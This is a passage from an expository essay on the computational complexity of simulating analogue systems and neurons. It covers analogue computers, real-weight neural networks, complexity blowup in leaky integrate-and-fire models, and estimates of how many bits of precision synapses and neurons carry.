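If each time step has length h, the error at the end, leaving rounding aside, is at most

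(hR / 2λ) × (e^(λT) − 1)

To get this below ε, the number of steps has to grow in proportion to R and to 1/ε. Rounding adds little work, since a simulation with a million steps needs only about 40 bits of precision at each step. The total work is therefore polynomial in R and 1/ε, and remains polynomial in the size of the problem if the number of variables grows polynomially and λ grows at most logarithmically.

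Two of these conditions matter a lot for brains. The first concerns precision. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of steps, as in the neuron example, so the guarantee is useful when the machine's user needs a few digits rather than hundreds.

The other is the factor e^(λT), which can be enormous. The leaky neuron in the earlier example had a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so λ is 100 per second, and over one second the factor is about 3 × 10^43. But the leak in that neuron shrinks errors instead of magnifying them, so between spikes a simulation does far better than the theorem guarantees. The factor becomes a problem only in systems that magnify errors.

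If P ≠ NP, the theorem also implies that no machine meeting these conditions can solve 3-SAT with polynomial resources. Vergis and colleagues compare this result with a network that Hopfield and Tank designed for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The network is an analogue circuit whose voltages settle into a low-energy state that represents a route. On problems with 10 and 30 cities it consistently found good routes, but it was not guaranteed to find the best one. Good solutions may be all a brain needs, but digital programs can also find good routes quickly.

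### Shannon's analogue computer and the length of a curve

In 1876 Lord Kelvin had the idea of solving differential equations by connecting mechanical integrators. The mechanical problems took more than fifty years to overcome, according to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018). A team under Vannevar Bush at MIT finished the first machine, the Differential Analyzer, in 1931. Claude Shannon, one of its operators, described an idealised version in 1941, the general purpose analog computer.

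Shannon's machine has four kinds of parts: constants, adders, multipliers and integrators. Connecting them amounts to writing down equations in which every rate of change is a polynomial in the machine's variables. For example, two integrators and a multiplication by −1 give

dy/dt = z,  dz/dt = −y

If y starts at 0 and z at 1, then y traces out a sine wave and z a cosine.

Shannon required the machine to output the value of a function at time t exactly when time t arrives. Under this rule, it cannot compute some ordinary functions, such as the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Later researchers let the user set the input as a starting value and wait while the output converges on the answer. Ulmann and colleagues explain that, with this change, the machine can compute exactly the same functions over a bounded range as a Turing machine can.

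Comparing speeds is harder, because anyone can make an equation run faster on paper. Take any machine that follows dy/dt = f(y) and change its equations to

dy/dt = f(y) × z,  dz/dt = z

with z starting at 1. The new machine goes through the same values of y, but at time t it has got as far as the old one would at time e^t. After 20 seconds it has covered what took the old machine about 485 million seconds, or 15 years. If duration were the measure of work, this would be an exponential speed-up for the price of one more integrator.

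The catch is that z has also grown to 485 million. If it started as one volt, the machine now needs 485 million volts.

Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, avoid this problem by measuring the length of the solution curve, which is the total distance the machine's state travels as its variables change. Running the machine faster doesn't shorten the curve. By this measure, the trick in the example above saves nothing, because z alone travels about 485 million units.

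With this measure, they proved that a digital computer can solve a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time if and only if some machine of Shannon's kind can solve it along a curve of polynomial length. The user encodes the problem in the starting values and watches one variable, which rises to 1 if the answer is yes and falls to −1 if it is no. A technical condition rules out machines that slow almost to a halt.

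One half of the proof builds equations that imitate a Turing machine. The equations store the symbols on the machine's tape as the digits of a number and correct small errors before they build up. The other half gives a digital method for following the curve, and the work it requires is polynomial in the curve's length and the number of bits of precision. This greatly improves on the 1986 theorem, in which the work could double with each additional bit. But the number of variables appears in an exponent in the new bound.

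| As this increases | Work guaranteed by the 1986 theorem | Work guaranteed by the length theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of precision | Exponential | Polynomial |
| Number of variables | Polynomial, if λ grows slowly enough | Exponential |
| Length of the run | Exponential in λT | Polynomial in the length of the curve |

For a fixed machine with a few dozen parts, the exponent is a constant, so the length theorem rules out an exponential speedup. A brain has billions of variables, so the 1986 theorem is more useful for it, if a few bits of precision are enough. Neither theorem gives a good guarantee for a system that has many variables and also needs many bits. Such a system isn't necessarily exponentially hard to simulate, since both theorems give only upper limits on the work and a better method may exist. The theorems also don't cover spiking neuron models, because a voltage that jumps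 back to zero after every spike isn't smooth.

Bournez and colleagues conjecture that the equivalence holds for every physically realistic computer large enough for quantum effects not to matter. This is essentially the extended Church–Turing thesis with an exception for quantum effects. They have proved it for Shannon's machines, which cover the analogue computers people used before digital ones replaced them, but mathematics alone cannot settle a conjecture about all of physics.

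### Precision works like memory

Just as the length of the curve corresponds to a digital computer's running time, precision corresponds to its memory. In *The complexity of computing in continuous time*, Blanc and Bournez (2024) proved that a digital computer can solve a problem with a polynomial amount of memory if and only if a numerically stable differential equation can solve it with a polynomial number of bits of precision. "Numerically stable" means, roughly, that small enough errors along the way don't spoil the answer.

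An analogue machine can store a tape as the digits of a number. A tape with 100 symbols needs a number with 100 reliable digits, so a machine that holds its quantities more precisely has more memory.

A computer can reuse its memory, so with n bits it can pass through up to 2^n states before it repeats itself. The class of problems that need only polynomial memory, called PSPACE, contains all of NP and probably much harder problems. An analogue quantity with many reliable digits might therefore take a digital computer a very long time to calculate, even if the analogue machine runs only briefly.

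Kawamura found equations for which this is very likely true, as Blanc and Bournez recount. Their rates of change are easy to compute and obey a Lipschitz condition, and their solutions stay between −1 and 1 over one unit of time. Calculating such a solution to n bits can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so no digital method can do it in time polynomial in n unless P = PSPACE. The result holds even for some infinitely smooth equations, so raising the order of the method, which works for polynomial equations, doesn't always help.

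Of these results, Kawamura's gives the exponential argument the most support. But he designed his equations to be hard, and the difficulty appears only as the number of bits of precision grows. At the 10 to 13 bits typical of analogue components, even a method whose work doubles with each added bit remains practical.

### Neural networks with exact real weights

Some writers hope that analogue machines offer more than speed. The philosopher Paul Churchland, whom Eliasmith cites, sees "a potentially severe limitation" in digital machines because they can use only rational numbers, while analogue ones can use all the reals. A theorem about neural networks appears to support him.

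Siegelmann and Sontag's *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* studies networks with a fixed number of simple neurons. At every step, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If all the weights are rational numbers, the networks are equivalent to Turing machines, with at most polynomial overhead. If even one weight can be irrational, the networks can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

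The extra power comes from the digits of that weight. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. But there is a real number whose nth digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network with this number as a weight wouldn't have to work out whether program n stops, because it could read the answer from the nth digit.

In Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, the weight encodes an infinite series of digital circuits, one for each input length. They write the weight in base 9 using only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which leaves gaps between the possible values so that neurons never have to distinguish two almost equal numbers. To read a digit, the network multiplies the number by 9, takes the whole part as the digit, and keeps the fractional part for the next step. The network can read and run a circuit with fewer than about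 1,000 neurons.

In polynomial time, these networks can solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly. A digital computer could also solve these problems in polynomial time if it had a suitable hint of polynomial length for each input length, but it may be impossible for any program to produce those hints. In exponential time, the networks can solve every yes-or-no problem, because the weight can encode all the answers.

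The weight is hard to make accurately enough, because each multiplication by 9 also multiplies any error in it by 9. A component accurate to one part in 10,000 gives only about four correct digits, and the digits after those reflect manufacturing errors.

Siegelmann and Sontag prove that a network running for T steps gives the same answers if every weight is cut off after a number of bits proportional to T. A digital computer given those bits could imitate the network with only polynomial overhead. The network's advantage therefore comes from the digits supplied in its weights rather than from faster processing by its neurons. Even at one bit per step, a run of 100 steps would need a weight accurate to one part in 10^30.

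They defend real weights by pointing out that physical constants, such as the stiffness of a spring, affect a system even if nobody can measure them exactly. But they also say that rational values would produce the same qualitative behaviour over any finite time. Only the long-term behaviour depends on the exact values, and a brain's synaptic strengths don't stay fixed for long. Noise would also obscure their exact values.

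Even unlimited precision probably wouldn't let these networks solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Siegelmann and Sontag note that if it did, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP would collapse into one near the bottom, which most computer scientists think very unlikely. However, Aaronson describes a 1979 result by Schönhage that a machine with more powerful operations can solve NP-complete and even PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time. The machine can add, multiply, divide and round down real numbers of unlimited precision, each in a single step, which lets it pack exponentially many bits into one number and work on all of them together.

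Aaronson objects that physics doesn't allow such numbers. Physicists infer from the behaviour of black holes that a region of space can hold at most about 1.4 × 10^69 bits per square metre of its surface. This limit is far too high to constrain any real circuit, but it is finite, and the number of bits Schönhage's machine needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Ulmann and colleagues also point out, without relying on black holes, that if an analogue machine's answers have to survive arbitrarily small disturbances, a Turing machine can compute everything it can.

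## Is even a single neuron hard to simulate exactly?

Siegelmann and Sontag's networks get their extra power from weights with endless digits, which nobody could build. In *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (April 2026), Fono, Wedlich and colleagues proved a theorem that needs no such weights. They showed that, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with ordinary parameters can turn an input current that a computer can calculate quickly into a voltage that no computer can calculate quickly to n bits.

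They call this a complexity blowup. Boche and Pohl (2021), in *Complexity Blowup if Continuous-Time LTI Systems are Implemented on Digital Hardware*, had already proved that it occurs in simple electrical filters. Together these results are the best formal support for the claim that analogue systems are exponentially hard to simulate, and they apply to a single cell.

### Functions that are easy to compute

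"Quickly" again means in polynomial time, but the program now has to compute a function f. It is given a number n, can read as many digits of the time t as it needs, and must return f(t) to within 2^−n. If its running time never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, then f is polynomial-time computable.

The sine function can be computed efficiently to high precision. For t between 0 and 1, a program can add up terms of the series t − t³/6 + t⁵/120 − …, which shrink so fast that three terms give 10 bits of precision and 14 terms give 100 bits. Exponentials can be computed efficiently for a similar reason.

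Some functions with short formulas don't qualify. One example, from *Parameterized Uniform Complexity in Numerics* (Kawamura, Müller and colleagues, 2012), is 1/ln(e/x), with the value 0 at x = 0. It rises so steeply from zero that a program needs about 1,500 binary digits of x to guarantee 10 bits of the answer, and about 1.5 million to guarantee 20. The blowup theorem excludes such functions as inputs, so any difficulty in the output must come from the neuron.

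### Counting solutions

In the counting version of 3-SAT, the task is to find how many assignments meet every condition in the list, not just whether any does. If the only condition is "X₁, X₂ or X₃ is true", seven of the eight possible assignments meet it. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains all problems of counting how many candidates pass a check that a program can run in polynomial time. The hardest problems in #P are called #P-complete.

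Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count of zero means there is none, and it is probably much harder. Toda proved that a fast method for any #P-complete problem would also solve every problem in a hierarchy of classes built on top of NP. The blowup theorem rests on the conjecture that no such method exists, written FP ≠ #P. This conjecture follows from P ≠ NP.

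### Hiding a count under a curve

In 1984 Harvey Friedman proved that a smooth function can be polynomial-time computable while its integral, the area under its curve up to time t, is #P-complete. *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (Kawamura, 2010) gives the intuition that finding an area amounts to counting the grid points under the graph.

Kawamura, Müller and colleagues describe a construction for a related problem, finding a function's maximum, and the same idea works for areas:

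1. Give every 3-SAT formula a code number N, adding dummy digits if necessary so that N is larger than the number of assignments.
2. Reserve a short stretch of time for formula N, starting near t = 1/N, and divide it into N slots, each 1/(3N³) wide. Each assignment gets one slot.
3. If an assignment meets every condition, put a smooth bump in its slot. Otherwise leave the curve at zero.
4. Make the bumps for formula N only N^(−ln N) high. This height shrinks faster than any power of N, which keeps the curve smooth even near t = 0, where infinitely many stretches crowd together.

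The height of this curve at any moment is easy to compute. A program finds the slot that contains t, checks the assignment for that slot, and works out the height of the bump if there is one. But the area under the curve over the stretch for formula N equals the area of one bump times the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. A program that could compute areas to enough bits in polynomial time could therefore also count the solutions of any formula in polynomial time.

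### Hiding the curve in a neuron's input

In the version of the model that Fono and colleagues use, an external input I_e drives a synaptic current I, which in turn drives the membrane voltage V. With V measured from its resting level and the currents scaled to millivolts, the equations are

τ_s dI/dt = −I + I_e

τ_m dV/dt = −V + I

where τ_s and τ_m are the time constants of the synapse and the membrane. The first equation has the solution

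I(t) = e^(−t/τ_s) I(0) + (1/τ_s) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)/τ_s) I_e(s) ds

so the current is a fading sum of everything that has come in. Now let f be Friedman's function and choose the input I_e(s) = e^(−s/τ_s) f(s). This input is easy to compute, because it is the product of two easy functions. Inside the integral the two exponentials combine into e^(−t/τ_s), which doesn't depend on s and can move outside:

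I(t) = e^(−t/τ_s) × [I(0) + (1/τ_s) ∫₀ᵗ f(s) ds]

Multiplying the synaptic current I(t) by e^(t/τ_s), subtracting I(0), and multiplying by τ_s gives Friedman's integral, so computing the current is as hard as counting.

The voltage V is no easier to compute than I, because the second equation can be rearranged as I = V + τ_m dV/dt. V is smooth enough that a program that could compute it in polynomial time could also compute its slope in polynomial time. Adding τ_m times the slope to V would then give I, and therefore the count.

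Fono and colleagues conclude that if FP ≠ #P, the leaky integrate-and-fire model exhibits complexity blowup. They prove the same for almost every linear differential equation with constant coefficients. The only exceptions are equations whose solution needs no integral. For example, y′ + y = u′ + u has the solution y = u if the two start at the same value. Solving these linear equations is never harder than #P. Boche and Pohl's examples of blowup include a resistor connected to a capacitor, which is roughly equivalent to a patch of cell membrane.

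### How much of this applies to real neurons?

Fono and colleagues give several reasons why the practical effect may be small. One is that their proof shows a bad input exists without constructing it. They take Friedman's function as given and cannot say which other currents would cause a blowup. The bumps described above show how to construct such a current, but a synapse is unlikely to receive one. Kawamura and colleagues call such functions "artificial" and say they "clearly do not arise in practical applications". The construction also depends on the neuron, because the factor e^(−s/τ_s) has to match the synapse's time constant. Whether one current could cause a blowup in many different neurons is an open question.

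The theorem also concerns only the worst case, so the neuron's response to almost every input current could still be easy to simulate. To determine how hard a typical current is, researchers would need a probability distribution over the possible inputs, and Fono and colleagues consider a suitable one difficult to find.

Another reason is that the equations describe the neuron only until it fires. If the blowup begins after the voltage has crossed the threshold, it doesn't affect the spike. The theorem of Fono and colleagues concerns the voltage at a given moment, and a voltage that is hard to compute to hundreds of bits may cross the threshold at a time that is easy to compute. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their claim that simulation can take a lot of computation when spike times have to be accurate.

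The user's freedom to ask about any moment also matters, because in the construction above the user picks a formula by choosing t. Kawamura and colleagues explain that if the user only ever wants the value at one fixed moment, the difficulty corresponds to a narrower class of problems, with only one instance of each length.

### The cost is in the bits

The most important caveat is that n is the number of bits of precision, not the number of neurons. The theorem applies to one neuron and gives no reason to think that the work per neuron increases in a larger brain.

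The construction above shows how many bits are needed before the hidden count matters. To count the solutions of formula N, a program has to detect a single bump of height N^(−ln N) and width 1/(3N³).

| Binary digits in the formula's code number | Assignments, at most | Bits needed to notice one bump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 100 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 340 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | about 1,900 |
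| 100 | about 10^30 | about 7,200 |

With 340 bits of precision, the hidden problem has at most a million assignments, which a laptop can check in about a second. A good analogue component has 13 bits of precision, and at that level the bumps for all code numbers above 10 are too small, even added together, to affect the answer.

An engineer could use fewer bits by designing the input for formulas of one size and amplifying the signal. But a formula with 20 variables has about a million possible counts, which take about 20 bits to tell apart. With only 10 bits, the engineer could encode an exact count for a formula with about 10 variables, which has 1,024 assignments to check.

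The work needed also has an upper limit that holds for every input current. The synaptic current at time t is a weighted average of its starting value and the past inputs, so a program can estimate it by sampling past moments at random and averaging the results. About 260,000 samples bring the typical error down to one part in 1,024 of the input's range, or roughly 10 bits of precision. Each further bit takes four times as many samples, so the work grows exponentially with the number of bits. Reaching 340 bits this way would be hopeless, but reaching 10 takes a computer a fraction of a second if the input itself is quick to compute.

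Konečný and Neumann (2017) make a similar point about the definition in *Representations and evaluation strategies for feasibly approximable functions*. If a program only has to get within 1/n of the answer, rather than within 2^−n, the integral of every polynomial-time computable function is also polynomial-time computable. Experiments are needed to determine how many bits neurons carry.

### "Faster than any polynomial" is not "exponential"

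Even for very large n, the theorem shows only that the work grows faster than any polynomial. Counting solutions may need exponential time, but FP ≠ #P doesn't imply that it does.

Because the bumps shrink so fast, the length of the formulas that matter grows only with the square root of n. A program that checks every assignment of every relevant formula needs roughly 2^(2.4√n) checks, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in n but grows far more slowly than 2^n. Other inputs could require more computation.

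### Inputs that escape the blowup

Friedman's function is smooth, meaning that it has a slope, the slope has a slope, and so on without end. Many familiar functions, including polynomials, sines, decaying exponentials and sums of these, meet a stricter condition. They are analytic, which means that they equal a power series around every point.

If the input current is analytic and polynomial-time computable, there is no blowup. A program can integrate its power series term by term, replacing each c t^k with c t^(k+1)/(k+1). The bump construction cannot work with analytic functions, because it leaves the curve at zero throughout the slot for each failed assignment, and an analytic function that is zero throughout one slot is zero everywhere.

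Some non-analytic functions are also easy to integrate. Kawamura and Ziegler (2018), in *Invitation to Real Complexity Theory*, describe wider classes of smooth functions that programs can integrate in polynomial time, though the time needed grows as the limits on their derivatives get looser. Konečný and Neumann also include functions with corners. They start from well-behaved smooth functions and allow arithmetic, composition, integration and taking the larger of two values. Every function built this way from polynomial-time computable pieces has a polynomial-time computable integral, and they argue that this covers most functions of practical interest. They also wrote a program to test this. Its running times fitted the theory fairly well, and differences between ways of representing functions appeared even at moderate accuracies. They take this as evidence that integration is easy in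 practice mainly because people use such a restricted set of functions, and that the choice between 1/n and 2^−n doesn't fully explain it.

### When the input is a series of spikes

Models of networks usually treat an incoming spike as an instantaneous pulse. If a pulse at time s raises the synaptic current by w, the current then decays as w e^(−(t−s)/τ_s), and the voltage that results is

V(t) = w × τ_s/(τ_m − τ_s) × [e^(−(t−s)/τ_m) − e^(−(t−s)/τ_s)]

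If τ_m is 10 milliseconds, τ_s is 5 milliseconds and w is 20 millivolts, the voltage peaks at 5 millivolts after 6.9 milliseconds and then decays. For several spikes, the program adds one such expression per spike, so a thousand spikes require at most two thousand exponentials. Computing each exponential takes time polynomial in n, so computing the voltage does too.

This assumes that the times and strengths of the spikes are easy to compute. Fono and colleagues point out that a train of spikes may already be complex. In that case the output may be hard to compute because of those spikes rather than because of the neuron.

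A simulator doesn't need to remember every past spike. Rotter and Diesmann (1999), in *Exact digital simulation of time-invariant linear systems with applications to neuronal modeling*, showed how to move a linear neuron model forward from one moment to the next without approximating the curve by straight lines. With the numbers above and a step of 1 millisecond, the update between spikes is

new I = 0.819 × I

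new V = 0.905 × V + 0.086 × I

The program computes the three constants from the exponentials once, to any chosen number of bits. The only remaining errors are rounding errors.

The program still has to find when the voltage reaches the threshold. Once it has an interval in which the voltage crosses from below to above, it can evaluate the formula at the midpoint, keep the half that contains the crossing, and repeat. Each round adds one bit of precision to the crossing time, so n bits take about n rounds.

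The one difficult case is when w is 40 millivolts, because the voltage then peaks at exactly 10 millivolts, the threshold in the earlier example. A program that works only with approximations can't determine whether the voltage reaches the threshold or stops just short, because comparing a finite number of digits can't prove that two numbers are equal. This problem is unrelated to #P, and in a real neuron noise would determine whether the voltage reached the threshold.

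### A common confusion about time steps

The blowup theorem is easy to confuse with the fact that simple time-stepping takes exponentially many steps. Euler's method needs about 2^n steps for n bits, while a fourth-order method needs about 2^(n/4). Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Bits of precision | Steps with Euler's method | Steps with a fourth-order method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 |
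| 20 | about 1 million | 32 |
| 52 | about 4.5 × 10^15 | 8,192 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 34 million |

These numbers describe two particular methods. The middle column is a reason not to use Euler's method, but it doesn't show that neurons are exponentially hard to simulate. By contrast, the blowup theorem rules out a polynomial-time solution by any method, for certain inputs.

The theorem still applies to higher-order methods. At any fixed order p, the number of steps grows as 2^(n/p). Raising the order as n increases works well only if the input's higher derivatives don't grow too fast. For an analytic function, the jth derivative is at most A × K^j × j! for some constants A and K. The derivatives of Friedman's function exceed every bound of this form.

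### Harder equations than a linear neuron's

The leaky neuron's equations are linear, so they can only add up their inputs, which leads to a counting problem. Nonlinear equations can be harder, because earlier events can change the effect of later ones. Solving Kawamura's equations from the previous section, for example, is PSPACE-complete.

Kawamura's proof uses logical puzzles that resemble games, such as "is there a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, some value of x₃ makes the formula true?" The solution of the equation stores partial answers in its digits. The Lipschitz condition keeps feedback weak, so each digit can influence only digits much further down, but he showed that this is enough to solve the puzzle.

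PSPACE is also the upper limit for such equations because Euler's method can solve them with little memory. The method may take 2^n steps, but at each step the program has to remember only the current state.

Smoothness helps less than one might hope. *Computational Complexity of Smooth Differential Equations* (Kawamura, Ota and colleagues, 2013) summarises or proves the results below, which apply to equations dy/dt = g(t, y) with an easily computed g.

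| Condition on g | How hard the solution can be |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition | PSPACE-complete |
| Infinitely smooth in t, differentiable once in y | PSPACE-complete |
| Infinitely smooth in t, differentiable k times in y | At least as hard as a hierarchy of counting problems that contains NP |
| Analytic | Polynomial time |

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations for ion channels are nonlinear, but they consist of exponentials and arithmetic and are analytic. This suggests that they are among the easy cases when the input is also analytic, at least for a fixed number of cells over a fixed time.

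Boche and Pohl (2020), in *Can every analog system be simulated on a digital computer?*, proved that an ideal capacitor can turn a computable input into an output that no computer can calculate. The current through a capacitor depends on how fast the voltage changes, and a computable function can have a slope that isn't computable. But Kawamura and Ziegler note that this can't happen if the slope's own rate of change is continuous. The leaky neuron also adds up its input instead of taking its slope, and the solution of a computable equation that meets a Lipschitz condition is always computable. The dispute over this neuron model is therefore about how much computation simulating it takes, rather than whether it can be simulated.

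Blowup also occurs in the equation for diffusion, which describes how a neurotransmitter spreads across a synapse. Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) proved this under similar assumptions about counting. They describe the difficulty as independent of the numerical method, but it does depend on how a program represents the input. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) shows that for the heat equation, which has the same form, easily computed starting conditions always lead to easily computed solutions if the program represents functions as sums of waves. In the simplest setting, each wave fades at its own rate, so the program only has to multiply each one by an exponential.

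## How much precision does a brain use?

Complexity blowup matters in practice only if a simulation needs many bits of precision. Neuroscientists have estimated how many bits a neuron or synapse uses from evidence such as the sizes of synapses and the timing of spikes, and most of their estimates are below eight.

### Where the noise comes from

A neuron's working parts are so small that chance affects them. Ion channels, for example, open and close at random. If a patch of membrane has N channels that act independently, and each is open for a fraction p of the time, the current through the patch typically strays from its average by a fraction

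√((1 − p) / (N × p))

The total current through 10,000 channels, each open a fifth of the time, strays from its average by about 2%. Smaller structures are much noisier. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) note in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* that a synapse may have only 2 to 20 NMDA receptors, of which a few conduct at any time. With 20 receptors, each open a fifth of the time, the current strays by about 45%.

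Synapses also fail. Bartol and colleagues take 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as representative probabilities that a spike releases any transmitter, so 50% to 90% of arriving spikes have no effect on the next cell. Axons are far more reliable. Eliasmith cites measurements by Lass and Abeles in which 10 centimetres of axon changed the timing of spikes by only a few microseconds.

Activity elsewhere in the brain adds further fluctuations. *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks Are Robust Against Low Synaptic Weight* (Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard model of the cortex under one square millimetre of its surface, in which every neuron also receives random spikes from outside the patch. In one group of neurons, each cell receives these spikes through 2,100 connections, at 8 spikes per second per connection. With the model's other settings, this input alone makes the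 membrane voltage fluctuate by about 1.6 millivolts, roughly a tenth of the 15 millivolts between rest and threshold. A simulation of the whole brain would include the neurons that send the spikes, so it would compute some of this input instead of treating it as noise.

### From noise to bits

Claude Shannon, who described the idealised analogue computer, also worked out how much information a noisy signal can carry. If the noise follows a bell curve, one reading of the signal conveys at most

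bits = ½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal's power divided by the noise's power, and power is proportional to the square of amplitude. If the noise's amplitude is 5% of the signal's, the signal has 20 times the amplitude and 400 times the power, which gives ½ log₂(1 + 400), or about 4.3 bits.

| Noise, as a share of the signal | Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits per reading |
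|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 400 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 10.0 |

Once the noise in a signal is small, halving it lets the signal carry one more bit. A signal carrying 100 bits would need noise of less than one part in 10^30.

Xue (2015), in *Recent Development in Analog Computation*, puts the brain's typical signal-to-noise ratio at 1 to 10. Shannon's formula, which uses a ratio of powers, gives 0.5 to 1.7 bits per reading if Xue's figures compare powers, and 0.5 to 3.3 bits if they compare amplitudes.

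### Counting the sizes of synapses

A synapse could store its strength more precisely than it transmits any one spike. To find out how precisely, Bartol and colleagues measured dendritic spines, the tiny bulges on a neuron's input branches where many synapses sit. The volume of a spine's head correlates strongly with the strength of its synapse.

One method for measuring the precision of learning at synapses relies on a natural experiment. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses have received the same spikes and been exposed to the same responses from the receiving cell, so a perfectly precise learning process would make them the same size. Any difference in size therefore measures how imprecise the process is.

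A block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, reconstructed from electron microscope images, contained 287 complete spines. It included 10 usable pairs in which one axon contacted two spines on the same branch, and tissue from two other rats supplied 7 more. Within a pair, head volumes typically varied by 8.3% of their average. When one axon contacted spines on two different branches, the figure was 39%, and those spines were no more alike than spines paired at random.

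The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common standard in studies of perception. Each size must be about 17% larger than the one below, and 26 such steps cover a factor of 60. Since 26 is about 2^4.7, a synapse can store about 4.7 bits. Requiring the observer to be right 76% of the time lowers the result slightly, to 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

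Seventeen pairs from one region of the rat brain is a small sample. Some of the same researchers revised the estimate in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). Using 10 pairs and a different way of sorting the spines, they found a typical variation of 12% and 24 distinguishable sizes, give or take about 5. Each synapse would store 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but some are more common than others, which reduces the figure to 4.1 bits.

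Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, got lower numbers from published measurements of several mammals and brain regions. They had no matched pairs, so they estimated the smallest meaningful difference in size from random molecular fluctuations within spines. By their estimate, spine volume and surface area hold 2 to 3 bits on average, and spine length holds 4 to 5. The length figure may not reveal much about stored strengths, because Bartol and colleagues found that spine neck length matched poorly even within their pairs.

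Errors in reconstructing the tissue could also have made the pairs look less alike than they are, so the real precision may be higher. But even if the true variation were ten times smaller than 8.3%, there would be about 245 distinguishable sizes, which is still only 8 bits.

Reading a synapse's strength precisely takes many spikes. With a release probability of 0.2, Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse has to average across 581 spikes to reduce the variation to 8.3%. At one spike per second, that takes almost ten minutes. They suggest that the spine does this averaging when it adjusts its size, using an enzyme that adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours. A simulation might therefore need about five bits to store each strength, even though a single spike carries much less information about it.

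### What precision costs

The resources needed for computation grow exponentially with precision in analogue systems but only polynomially in digital ones, as Xue reports from Sarpeshkar's 1998 comparison. The table below shows the growth in energy use for a single analogue wire, which quadruples with each bit, and for digital circuits that add or multiply by the schoolbook method. Each column is relative to that method's own energy use at 4 bits, so the table doesn't show which method uses the least energy.

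| Bits | One analogue wire | Digital addition | Digital multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | about 66,000 | 3 | 9 |
| 16 | about 17 million | 4 | 16 |

This exponential growth is on the analogue side, whereas the argument about brains depends on exponential growth on the digital side. By this rule, a neuron that held its voltage to 100 bits of precision would use more than 10^57 times as much energy as one that held it to 4 bits.

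In *Analog synthetic biology*, Sarpeshkar (2014) calculated how precise addition in a yeast cell must be before a digital method uses less energy or fewer molecules than an analogue one. The analogue method needs two genes that make the same protein, so the total amount of protein is the sum. A digital adder for 10-bit numbers needs 163 signals, each carried by a protein whose level is either high or low. The analogue method used less energy up to nearly 10 bits of precision and fewer molecules up to nearly 8. At 10 bits, though, one addition would take almost all of the cell's energy. These thresholds depend on the task and the technology, but Sarpeshkar thinks cells probably compute with analogue parts that are precise to between 2 and 5 bits.

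Cells and engineers can avoid the exponential rise in energy use by spreading a precise number over several imprecise parts. Sarpeshkar describes a chip that adds 16-bit numbers using four analogue units, each precise to 4 bits. A single wire with 16 bits of precision would need about 17 million times the energy of a 4-bit wire. Four 4-bit wires need only four times the energy of one, plus the energy to pass carries between them.

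Digital signals also stop noise from building up in such a system. If a signal passes through 100 analogue stages and each adds independent noise of 5%, the total noise reaches 50%. A pulse that every stage restores to full size doesn't degrade like this. Neurons appear to combine the two methods. They add up their inputs as continuous voltages, which takes little energy, and send the results over long distances as all-or-none spikes. Sarpeshkar therefore considers the brain a hybrid, with its information distributed over a very large number of moderately precise cells.

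### What noise does to a network's power

Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can compute things a Turing machine can't if their weights have infinitely many exact digits. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise removes this advantage. A noisy network can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Such a machine can check whether a message of any length contains an even number of 1s, which requires storing only "even" or "odd", but not whether it contains equally many 0s and 1s, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

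The theorem covers networks of noisy spiking neurons, even with unlimited time and weights that can be any real numbers. The noise must be reasonably smooth, meaning that its probabilities don't change abruptly from one state to the next. The network must also give the right answer with a probability that stays a fixed amount above one half.

This doesn't make brains weaker than computers, because any real computer has limited memory and is also a finite automaton. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long a digital simulation would take. The automaton may have an enormous number of states, but a simulation only has to track the network's current state.

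Noisy networks can still compute a great deal. Maass and Orponen show that for any task a finite automaton can do, some analogue network can do it without error as long as the noise stays below some limit. *On the computational power of noisy spiking neurons* describes how to build logic circuits and finite automata from noisy spiking neurons, with reliability as high as the designer wants.

Noise is more damaging when there is no limit on how far it can move the network's state. Suppose that at every step there is a 1% chance that noise moves the whole network to a random state unrelated to its previous one. After 500 steps, the chance that the network still holds any trace of its starting state is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. In a large network with independent noise in each neuron, a complete reset is extremely unlikely in any one step, so the network's memory can last much longer.

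### How coarse can synapses be?

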